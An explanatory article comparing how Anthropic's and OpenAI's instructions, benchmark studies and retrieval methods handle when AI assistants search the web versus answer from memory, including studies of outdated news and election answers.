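Version-like names are a reason to search even if the general concept is familiar. Anthropic's examples are "v0", "o3" and "2.5". The danger with "v0" and "o3" is that older text uses the same strings for other things. A bare "2.5" is just a number, so it always looks familiar, and only the rest of the conversation shows which product it belongs to.

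A version number also shows that the product's maker releases new versions, so a model that recognises the product may still lack information about later ones. In terms of the decay formula, the name suggests that *T* is short. The advice will trigger some wasted searches, such as one about an old program whose last version came out decades ago, but it doesn't require the model to assess its own knowledge.

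### The Fable 5 prompt

Anthropic seems to have removed the search-first section soon afterwards. A comparison that a user posted online, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, shows the section in the Opus 4.8 prompt but not in the Claude Fable 5 prompt. The copy of the Fable 5 prompt is shorter, at 207 lines compared with 234, and lacks two other short sections, one about declining requests only when they pose a serious risk and one about not citing the system prompt to users.

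Anthropic may therefore have been trimming the prompt in general. It may also have found that the newer model searched often enough without the section, but that is a guess. The missing section doesn't prove that the rule is gone, because the Opus 4.8 prompt repeated it elsewhere, including in its closing reminders. The Fable 5 copy still strictly requires Claude to search Anthropic's documentation before answering questions about the company's products.

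### Claude with search turned off

The published prompt for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers chats in which Claude can't search the web. For news and current office holders, Anthropic tells Claude to give the latest information it has, say that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. Anthropic also tells Claude not to confirm or deny claims it can't verify about events after June 2026.

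If a user asks in December 2026 who runs a company, Claude should name the person who ran it in June, say that this may have changed and suggest turning search on. If the user replies that this person resigned in October, Claude should say that it can't tell whether that's true. Like the similar rule in the Opus 4 prompt, this rule prevents false denials but leaves the user's question unanswered.

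Anthropic handles possible fabrications more strictly than possible stale facts. If Claude gives a web address, figure or name it can't verify, it should say that it is unverified. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. This is reasonable because a name that may be out of date was probably right once and may still be, whereas an invented name is almost certainly wrong.

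Claude's instructions on caveats are nearly the opposite when search is on. In the Opus 4.8 copy, Claude should not mention a knowledge cutoff or a lack of real-time data, and should not reply with only a disclaimer.

How Claude handles questions about Anthropic's products depends on whether search is on. If a user asks how many messages they can send, Claude looks up the answer when search is on. Otherwise, it should say that it doesn't know and point to the company's support site.

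The search-off policy could lead to many warnings, because Claude should add one wherever its knowledge could be out of date, which includes most facts about the present. If nearly every answer carries a warning, users may stop noticing the ones that matter. Anthropic partly addresses this by telling Claude to keep disclaimers brief and to mention its cutoff only when relevant.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

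OpenAI publishes guides with sample prompts that developers can adapt when they build products on its models. These prompts are separate from ChatGPT's own instructions. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) gives a strict sample prompt for a web research agent, an assistant whose main job is to search and report.

The agent must browse for every request that isn't creative, unless the user tells it not to. For a creative request, it may skip browsing only if it is absolutely sure that research is unnecessary. Topics that require browsing include news, prices, office holders, travel, recommendations of any kind and general questions such as what an AI agent is.

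The unofficial copy of ChatGPT's instructions from August 2025 also contains the phrase "on the fence". That makes the copy somewhat more credible, since OpenAI may have adapted its own instructions for the guide.

The table shows how three sets of instructions would treat the same requests. The Claude 4 entry for the head of a company is an interpretation, because that case doesn't appear in Willison's extracts.

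| Request | Claude 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | OpenAI's research agent (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about flowers | Memory | Memory | Memory |
| An explanation of special relativity | Memory | Memory | Search |
| The capital of France | Memory | Memory | Search |
| The head of a company | Memory, with an offer to search | Search | Search |
| Today's weather | Search | Search | Search |

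OpenAI's sample is much broader than Anthropic's rule because it applies to almost every factual request, whether or not the answer can change. People who choose a research tool probably expect it to search, so the breadth makes some sense there. In a general assistant, the sample would delay many answers that the model could give correctly from memory.

Singh and Okcular also say that an assistant without tools should answer in general terms when prices, releases or policies may have changed, and add that its details may be out of date. This is more cautious than Anthropic's policy. If a user asked about a subscription, Claude would give the last price in its training data with a warning, while a model following OpenAI's advice might explain how the subscription works without naming a price. Claude's answer is more useful if the price hasn't changed, but some users will remember the number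 and forget the warning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from 2026, advises developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules. For judgement calls, such as when to search, it recommends decision rules. According to OpenAI, older prompts often specified every step because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 such detail can get in the way or make answers mechanical.

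The same guide introduces a retrieval budget, a rule for when to stop searching. In the sample, the model starts with one broad search and answers if the top results support the main point. It searches again only in cases such as when a required fact is missing, the user asked for a full comparison, or the answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim. It should not search again just to improve the phrasing or add examples.

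With this sample, the model still starts by searching when a question is ordinary, so it differs from the December 2025 sample more in how many searches the model makes than in whether it searches at all. But this sample is meant for answers that need sources, so it doesn't show that OpenAI wants a search before every factual reply.

OpenAI's latest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, gives no advice on when to search the web. Its sample prompts address behaviours OpenAI has seen in the two GPT-6.2 models, such as stopping to propose a next step when the model could have carried on. The omission may mean that OpenAI saw no serious problem with how these models decide when to search, but it is only weak evidence of that. One sample prompt discourages the model from offering to do work instead of doing it, much as Anthropic told Claude not to offer a search that the user had already asked for.

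### What OpenAI's Model Spec says

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this ranking places giving no answer above a wrong guess.

The document lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty and tells the assistant to use reasoning and tools to become more confident where appropriate. The assistant should express any remaining doubt if it would or should affect what the user does, and should be more careful when an error could cause serious harm. These instructions are guidelines, the document's lowest level of authority, so developers and users can override them.

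In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the assistant searches and reports an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. In the rejected answer, it gives 6,109,644 from the 2022 census, and OpenAI comments that this knowledge is probably out of date.

But the first figure is 14% higher than the second. A country's population is very unlikely to grow that much in under three years, so most of the gap must come from differences between the sources. OpenAI clearly wants the assistant to search in this example, but the newer figure isn't necessarily more accurate. It would have been better to give both figures with their dates.

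According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter when a user mentions an event that isn't in the model's training data.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 guidance on uncertainty probably still reflects what OpenAI wants. However, OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 version that its models do not yet fully follow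 it.

### A blanket rule or judgement?

The argument for a blanket rule is that a model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. An assistant that searches only when its confidence is low won't check the outdated facts it states with high confidence, which are the most likely to mislead users. When Gemini 3 had high confidence that the year was 2024, a rule based on uncertainty would not have led it to look up the date. A rule to search for all questions about prices or office holders would work even when the model is confident and wrong. Developers can also test such a rule easily, because they can see whether the model searched without having to find out what it has learned.

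The case for judgement is partly that it avoids needless searches, and partly that it can handle situations the rule's author didn't foresee. A user may paste in today's price list and ask which item is cheapest. A rule to search before answering any question about prices, read literally, would send the assistant to the web for figures it already has. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 revision, similarly argues for teaching models about human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

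How much a model saves by judging when to search depends on how well it picks the questions to look up. Suppose users ask 100 questions about office holders. As in the earlier example, the model's answers are wrong 13% of the time from memory and 4% of the time after a search, and each search costs 2 units.

The table compares always searching, never searching, and searching for only a fifth of the questions. The figures for the third option are based on the assumption that the methods in Elbadry and colleagues' simulation would catch the same shares of wrong answers here: 45% using the model's uncertainty and 63% using the classifier that read its internal activity. The last two columns add the harm from errors to the cost of searching.

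| Approach | Searches | Wrong answers | Total if an error does 100 units of harm | Total if an error does 20 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use memory | 0 | 13 | 1,300 | 260 |
| Always search | 100 | 4 | 600 | 280 |
| Search a fifth, chosen by uncertainty | 20 | 8.0 | 835 | 199 |
| Search a fifth, chosen by the classifier | 20 | 5.6 | 601 | 152 |

When errors are serious, the blanket rule clearly beats a model that relies on its own uncertainty and does as well as the much better classifier. But when errors are minor, it is the worst of the four, slightly worse than never searching.

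The calculation somewhat understates the value of judgement, because a sensible assistant would search on more than a fifth of the questions when the stakes were high. Its figures also come from small models, and today's leading assistants may be better at choosing when to search. But it suggests that a blanket rule suits questions whose answers are important and change over time, and is a poor choice for everything else.

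The two approaches differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Anthropic's strict rule left Claude to decide which facts could have changed, and OpenAI's advice to prefer judgement came with a sample that starts with a search. They differ mainly when a model is confident about a fact that could have changed. The Opus 4.8 prompt required a search in that case, while a developer who follows OpenAI's later advice might let the model answer from memory.

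### Who makes the decision?

The model doesn't always decide alone whether to search. A developer can force a search or withhold the search tool, and a user may be able to turn search off. Some products also use a classifier, a separate program that sorts questions before they reach the model. Each of these decisions is based on different information.

The model can use the whole conversation and its training on the subject, but it decides whether to search using the same memory that may be out of date. A developer knows what the product is for but has to set the search policy before anyone asks a question. Users know best how much depends on the answer. However, few know the model's training cutoff, so it is hard for them to guess which facts it lacks.

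A classifier is usually small and cheap to run, and it doesn't necessarily share the main model's errors. But its own errors can be hard to correct, because the main model can't search if the software hasn't given it a search tool. Perplexity made this general kind of mistake when it failed on the Venezuela question, which its system had flagged as likely fraud.

How the classifier and the model are combined matters as much as how accurate each one is. Suppose 100 questions need a search, the classifier flags 95% of them, the model flags 90%, and their errors are independent. If a search runs only when both flag the question, about 86 of the questions get one. If either can trigger a search, more than 99 do.

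Letting either the classifier or the model trigger a search leads to more unnecessary searches than requiring both to agree. If each wrongly calls for a search on 20% of the questions that don't need one, the assistant searches unnecessarily on 36% of those questions when either can trigger a search, and on 4% when both must agree. A company that wants to save money will tend to require agreement, even where a missed search does users more harm than an unnecessary one.

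### The complaints about Gemini

The AI Downside's blog post *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (August 2026) argues that Google uses a classifier to decide, for each question, whether Gemini gets its search tool. Without the tool, the post says, Gemini answers from memory and doesn't indicate to the user that it hasn't searched.

The post cites complaints on Google's own help forum, with titles such as "Gemini refuses to use search tool". It also describes a Reddit user's test in which Gemini searched when asked about the weather in English, but never when given the Finnish word for weather. In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that it should check current conditions, then that it didn't have the tool. The post quotes a leaked Gemini instruction that forbids search queries for the prompt being answered. Users have reportedly seen this instruction alongside one that tells the model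 always to use search.

The forum titles are good evidence that people have had this problem, but not of its cause. The Finnish test suggests that the cause is systematic. Either a classifier that handles Finnish badly or a model that makes worse search decisions in Finnish would explain the result. The model's remark about the missing tool makes the classifier more likely, although models can be wrong about their own tools. One user's test and a leaked prompt aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

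According to Google's developer documentation, by contrast, the model decides whether to search. Both accounts could be true, since the documentation covers the developer interface and the complaints are about the consumer app. According to The AI Downside, Google hasn't published an explanation. The complaint that Gemini sometimes fails to search is therefore credible, but the explanation for it is unproven.

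The AI Downside accepts that a classifier can be reasonable, because most messages don't need the web and searching for every one would be slow. It objects that the classifier fails silently and that the user has no control over it. The post mentions a report that the app's code contains an unreleased "Search" button. The button would help people who suspect an answer is out of date, but not those who have no reason to doubt it.

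### Telling users whether the assistant searched

In the Opus 4.8 copy, Anthropic tells Claude to search without explaining or justifying it, which keeps answers short. But Claude is also not supposed to mention its knowledge cutoff, so if it wrongly skips a search, the user may get no warning. An answer from memory can look just like one that the assistant has checked. Links are the usual clue that it searched, but their absence is easy to miss.

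An answer with links can still be partly from memory. In the earlier tax example, a link at the end wouldn't show that the assistant had checked only the rates. Singh and Okcular's sample prompt handles this better by requiring a citation after each paragraph, or short group of related sentences, that contains less obvious claims from the web. It also forbids the agent to cite web sources if the user has asked it not to browse.

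A short label, such as "from memory, as of June 2026" or "searched today", could make the difference clear. The software around the model could add it automatically, because it runs every search and so has a record of each one. The label then wouldn't depend on the model reporting its own actions correctly. It would still have to distinguish a search that found an answer from one that found nothing useful, because otherwise "searched today" could make a guess look like a checked fact.

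## How well do assistants decide when to search?

Assistants usually search for recent news and rarely for textbook facts, but the choice depends partly on whether the question contains a word such as "recent". When researchers recorded each search decision, most of the products they tested made more errors after searching than by failing to search, and one product hardly searched at all.

To judge a search decision, researchers need to know whether the model searched and whether it needed to. The API output usually shows whether it searched. The need to search depends on what the model has learned, which is hard to measure directly, so researchers write questions that a model can almost certainly answer from memory, or almost certainly can't.

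### Common knowledge and two days of news

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested models on 400 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o mini. Half ask for widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half ask about details from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers know, all the models had finished training months before those articles appeared. Every question offers the option "not enough information", so a model can always abstain.

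Five products answered each question twice, once without search and once with the option to use their own company's search tool. An ideal assistant would search for all the news questions and none of the others.

| Product | Searched on news questions | Searched on common knowledge | News questions right with the tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 83% |
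| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 42% |

The fifth product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is missing from the table because the test software recorded a search for every answer, whether or not the model had searched.

Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, searched too rarely, but mostly not out of overconfidence. It searched on 39 news questions and got 38 of them right. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. That would have been a good response from a model without tools, but Mistral Small had a search tool and was nearly always right when it used it.

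The instructions may have contributed, because the model was supposed to answer from its own knowledge and search only for current information or obscure facts it lacked. Grok 4 Fast received the same instructions and still searched on 90% of the news questions, so they can't be the whole explanation.

The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are hard to interpret. The model abstained after 79 of its 124 searches on news questions, and in 31 of those cases its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, much as Gemini 3 had denied that it was 2025. But the test software also cut this model's output to 100 tokens and extracted the final answer in a second step, so the search results may have been lost in that process.

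Even with search turned off, all five models largely distinguished the two kinds of question. They abstained on 43% to 77% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the others.

### The two scores

Pathirage and Srijomkwan summarise the decisions in two scores, each from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions. A model gains a point if it searches and answers correctly. It loses a point if it skips the search and answers wrongly, abstains, or picks the right option for the wrong reason. Other outcomes count as zero, and the score is the total divided by the number of questions.

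On the question about the metal, a model gains a point if it searches and chooses gold, and loses one if it guesses silver from memory. It scores zero if it searches but still chooses silver, because the search tool may have caused the error. GPT-5 mini gained 154 points on the 200 news questions and lost 6 by answering wrongly or abstaining without searching, for a score of (154 − 6)/200 = 0.74. Subtracting a few right answers that had poor reasons lowers the score to 0.72. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.73 and Mistral Small −0.51.

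On common-knowledge questions, the Knowledge Integrity Score gives a model a point for answering correctly from memory with a sound reason, and deducts one for searching or abstaining. For example, a model that searches before naming the Arms Trade Treaty loses a point even though its answer is correct. Mistral Small scored 0.80, GPT-5 mini 0.79 and Grok 4 Fast 0.76.

A model that never searches can do very well on the second score, as Mistral Small did, so the two scores should be read together. The second score also depends heavily on another language model's judgements of the stated reasons, which nobody checked against human judgements. When the reasons were ignored, all three products scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

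The first score penalizes abstaining without a search as much as a wrong guess. That is reasonable for measuring search decisions, since the model should have used its tool. But a user is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong answer, so Mistral Small's low score overstates the harm.

### How much depends on the word "recent"

Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained a time cue, meaning a year from 2024 onwards or a word such as "recent", "latest", "current" or "today". Only one of the common-knowledge questions did. A simple program that searched whenever a question contained a time cue would therefore have made the right choice on more than half the news questions, without assessing whether it could answer them from memory.

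| Product | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without one | Awareness score, with a time cue | Awareness score, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

The scores fall further than the search rates because a model that skips a search misses the point it could have earned and may lose another as a penalty.

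An assistant's apparent awareness of its limits is therefore partly a reaction to words like "currently," which people often leave out. "Who runs the company?" and "Who currently runs the company?" need the same answer, but an assistant may be less likely to search for the first. Anthropic's instruction to treat "current" and "still" as signals to search would help only with the second.

Wording can't fully explain when assistants search, though. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched on about four in five news questions that had no cue, compared with one in a hundred common-knowledge questions. They may have reacted to unfamiliar names or to details that sounded like news.

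The two groups of questions may also differ in other ways, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted existing questions after the test. Asking the same question with and without the word "recent" would show how much the word itself matters.

### What the test leaves out

The questions cover two extremes, common knowledge and news. With search turned off, every model answered at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions correctly, so the test contains few obscure facts or names the models only partly know. The news questions mostly concern events absent from the models' training data, so the models usually had no outdated answer in memory to mislead them. The test largely omits the hardest search decisions, such as whether to look up an office holder the model remembers well.

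The models are also small, and most date from 2025. Each answered every question only once per condition. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received the instructions given to the others, including the sentence discouraging searches, so its tie with Grok 4 Fast doesn't show that the two would behave alike under the same instructions.

Some of the questions are faulty. One relies on a television premiere on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday, and others refer to "the article" without saying which. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched and then abstained on 12% of the news questions, which was probably the best response to some of them. Other questions are too easy to guess. Without search, models answered 69% to 79% of the news questions correctly, while choosing randomly among the four answers would get 25% right.

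### Facts that changed after training

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested the harder case, in which a model remembers an answer that is no longer true. The study's current version covers GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in August 2026.

Kale began with 783 static questions about fixed facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. The 288 dynamic questions are rewritten from some of these. For example, a question about who ran a company in 2021 becomes one about who runs it now. Kale kept only those whose answers had changed after the latest of the models' cutoffs, so a remembered answer was always wrong. The models could search up to twice per question, but the prompt didn't encourage them to search.

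On these changed facts, the search rate ranged from 87.5% for GPT-5 mini to 93.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whenever the models skipped the search, they answered incorrectly. Search rates could be lower for ordinary questions, because Kale used cues such as "currently" and "as of now" in the rewritten questions.

The models also searched on 77% to 87% of the static questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 78% of them, although the same version searched on only 1% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's common-knowledge questions. The difference must come largely from the questions and the set-up. From memory, GPT-5 mini got 99% of the common-knowledge questions right but only 52% of Kale's static ones, so it had good reason to search more on Kale's. All of Kale's static questions also contain a time reference, such as "in 2010", which may have prompted searches, though nobody has tested this.

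The models chose fairly well which static questions to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini was right on 94% of the questions it didn't look up, compared with 52% for the whole set. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 79%, compared with 41%. The models are evidently fairly good at distinguishing facts they have learned from facts they haven't. They can't reliably identify which facts have changed, as Elbadry and colleagues also found.

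### Accuracy and confidence with search

Search made the answers much more accurate, especially those of the smaller models. The last column of the table shows an alternative in which the model didn't decide whether to search. Kale's software ran a Google search for every question, then had the model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results and answer from that summary.

| Model | Static questions, from memory | Static questions, search available | Changed facts, search available | Changed facts, Google search every time |
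|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |

On the static questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 looked up, searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 correct ones wrong. Strict marking may partly explain the low accuracy on changed facts, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched one of a prepared list of acceptable wordings.

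Kale also asked the models how confident they were, from 0 to 1, and compared this with how often they were right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. With search available, this error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

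Kale's figures suggest that a model's stated confidence becomes a poorer guide to its accuracy once it can search. Kale concludes more specifically that search makes models overconfident, which is plausible but doesn't quite fit the figures. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time with search, so it can't have been overconfident by more than 0.09 on average, because confidence stops at 1. Its error of 0.17 must therefore include some answers in which it was too cautious, unless Kale calculated the error on only some of the questions.

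### Not searching or searching badly

The two studies can be used to estimate how many errors came from not searching. In the table, a miss is any question the product didn't answer correctly, including any it declined to answer. The shares are calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Product | Missed | Missed without searching | Share of misses without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
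| November 2025 news | GPT-5 mini | 17.5% | 3.0% | 17% |
| November 2025 news | Grok 4 Fast | 17.0% | 4.5% | 26% |
| November 2025 news | Mistral Small | 58.1% | 57.6% | 99% |
| Changed facts | GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Changed facts | GPT-5 | 28.6% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Changed facts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.2% | 9.0% | 23% |
| Changed facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 18% |

For every product except Mistral Small, most errors came after a search. Making these assistants search more often would therefore fix only a minority of their errors. Some of the extra searches would also fail, so even the errors in the fourth column wouldn't all be fixed.

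GPT-5's results show how much searching more often and searching better might each improve accuracy. It got 71% of the changed facts right overall, and about 78% of those it looked up. If it had searched every time with the same success, its accuracy would have risen by about 6 points, to 78%. Kale's Google set-up reached 91%, so the other 13 points must come from how it searched and what it found. The comparison can't separate the effect of Google's search engine from that of a better query or shorter results.

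Two reviewers sorted the failed searches by the earliest mistake that explained the wrong answer. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched only for "OKF CEO" and found the current CEO. A model asked for the president of Mozambique in 1996 relied on a newspaper article from 1975. Another found a list of Olympic host cities but named Tokyo as the latest Summer host instead of Paris.

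On the changed facts, poor queries accounted for 45% of GPT-5 mini's failed searches, poor sources for 45%, and misread evidence for 11%. The split was similar for the two Claude models. The shares for GPT-5 add up to 107%, so at least one of them is wrong. Kale also gives two different totals for GPT-5's searches on these questions, 439 in one place and numbers that add up to 352 in another. The broad pattern for GPT-5 is more reliable than any single figure.

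### Newer products

Neither study includes today's leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest thing to a broad test of current products comes from the trade site Search Engine World. Its *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports how 15 AI systems answered questions in English and German about facts that had changed. Of the 1,500 scored answers (100 per system), 242, or 16%, were outdated or wrong.

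Claude gave no outdated or wrong answers, DeepSeek gave 3, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 16, Perplexity 21 and Copilot 52. Copilot visibly ran web searches, so its errors were not mainly due to a failure to search. The same system could also give information from different years depending on whether the question was in English or German.

Each system gave only 100 answers, so small differences in the ranking could easily be due to chance. Even Claude's perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. But the gap between Claude and Copilot is far too large to be chance. The test shows that a product can get nearly all changed facts right, but not whether Claude did so because it was better at deciding when to search or at searching itself.

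### Outdated answers about the news

Studies of how assistants answer news questions mostly grade the final answer, without separating answers that followed a search from those given from memory. They show how often people receive outdated facts, but usually not why.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the best-known study with the BBC. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them (EBU, 2025). Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

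Several errors were outdated facts. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which covers the German broadcaster's part of the study, describes answers that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, and others that named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death. A model could make any of these errors by answering from memory or by searching and reading an old page.

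The 45% is therefore a very poor measure of how often assistants fail to search. Even the 20% with major accuracy problems includes errors made after a search, so it is only an upper limit on the share of answers in which skipping a search caused such a problem. One answer wrongly claimed that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where it is unregulated, and the error could have come from memory or a bad page.

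Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing, since 72% of Gemini's answers attributed information wrongly or gave no sources. An answer without sources may mean that Gemini didn't search, or that it searched and left out the links.

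The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. In a BBC study from February, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later round, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun a test that repeats the same questions every day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from ten weeks of testing, staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change of policy. They also made errors unrelated to time, such as presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

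Asking the same question more than once can reveal inconsistent search decisions, like the one the Tow Center suspected behind ChatGPT's answers about Venezuela. If an answer changes from wrong to right overnight, the likely causes are a different decision about whether to search, different search results or chance. Recording whether the assistant searched before each answer would help tell these apart.

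### Voting questions

The most detailed evidence from 2026 concerns the US midterm elections, where an answer with an outdated deadline could keep someone from voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features.

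In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

These rates combine errors from not searching with errors from searching badly, and the two can't be separated. But the full set of 151,872 answers, which also covers questions about candidates and races, contains 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. The assistants therefore searched for a large share of the questions, though an average can't show how many answers had no sources. Many of the errors probably came from the pages the assistants found or from how they read them.

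Claude's result is very different from its perfect score on Search Engine World's changed facts. Voting rules vary by state and often have exceptions, so they are harder to report correctly than a single changed fact. Claude may also search differently in Anthropic's apps than through the API, where the company's system prompt doesn't apply.

The researchers also asked voting questions in Spanish, and 32% of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An assistant that can search should rarely leave a voter without an answer.

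Other election tests found higher error rates, but they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in which almost 36% of election answers had at least one factual error. These rates can't be compared directly with Gardner's 13.9%, because an answer can be incomplete without being wrong, and a long answer has more chances to contain an error.

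For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The newspaper found that the chatbots often went wrong by citing websites with incorrect information that seemed to have been written with the help of AI. Telling a chatbot to search more often wouldn't prevent that kind of error, but telling it to check the state election office's site might.

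## Can a model be trained to know when to search?

Training can teach a model to search for facts it doesn't remember and to search less often for facts it does. It rarely teaches a model to search for facts that have changed. Most training questions are graded against a fixed answer key, so a model that gives the old answer from memory is still marked correct.

### Searching for little-known subjects

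An early rule used the popularity of a question's subject to decide when to search. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on facts in Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered about 34% of the questions correctly from memory, and 41% when software searched a copy of Wikipedia every time and put the best paragraph into the prompt. But GPT-3 got some questions right only when it answered from memory, so choosing the better method for each question would have raised the score to 51%.

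The rule sets a popularity threshold for each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors. To find it, the researchers tried different page-view counts on sample questions and kept the one that gave the most right answers. For a new question, software looks up the subject's page views, searches if they are below the threshold, and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. The best version reached 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. (For popular subjects, that version had GPT-3 write its own background text before answering.)

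Small models store too few facts for the rule to help much. *When to Retrieve* (2024) applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The best threshold was 707,000 page views, which led the model to search for 99.86% of the questions.

Page views also don't show how often the facts about a subject change. Pennsylvania is a popular subject, so a large model following the rule might answer from memory and name a former governor. Tuning a threshold on PopQA can't reveal this problem, because PopQA mostly asks about birthplaces, fathers, composers and other things that stay the same.

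### Searching when the next words look uncertain

FLARE, a method from 2023, uses the model's own probabilities and makes a new search decision for every sentence. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe these steps:

1. The model drafts the next sentence of its answer.
2. If every token in the draft reaches a set probability, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, software blanks out the least likely tokens, or turns them into a question, and searches with the result.
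4. The model rewrites the sentence using what the search found, then drafts the next one.

Suppose the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, but the model gave the university's name a low probability. Searching with the whole sentence might bring up misleading pages about Pennsylvania. Leaving out the name makes the search more likely to find the correct university, the University of Delaware.

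FLARE worked best on questions that combine two facts. On one set of these questions, a GPT-3.5 model got 28% right without searching, 39% with a single search at the start and 51% with FLARE. On ambiguous questions that need long answers, FLARE scored only about one point higher than a single search, and on two other sets it didn't improve results significantly.

Low probability is an imperfect sign of missing knowledge. A token can be unlikely just because the sentence could be phrased in several good ways, which triggers a needless search. Stale facts are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a company with a new head, the model gave the old name a probability of 90%, so FLARE would accept it without searching if the threshold were 80%. If the change came after the model's training cutoff, almost no practical threshold would trigger a search.

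For facts that haven't changed, simple measures of a model's uncertainty can work about as well as specialized methods for deciding when to search. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 established uncertainty measures with eight newer methods built specifically for this decision. The established measures led to similarly accurate answers with less computation, but they became much worse at identifying what the model knew when the researchers applied them to unfamiliar question sets.

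### Training a model to request documents

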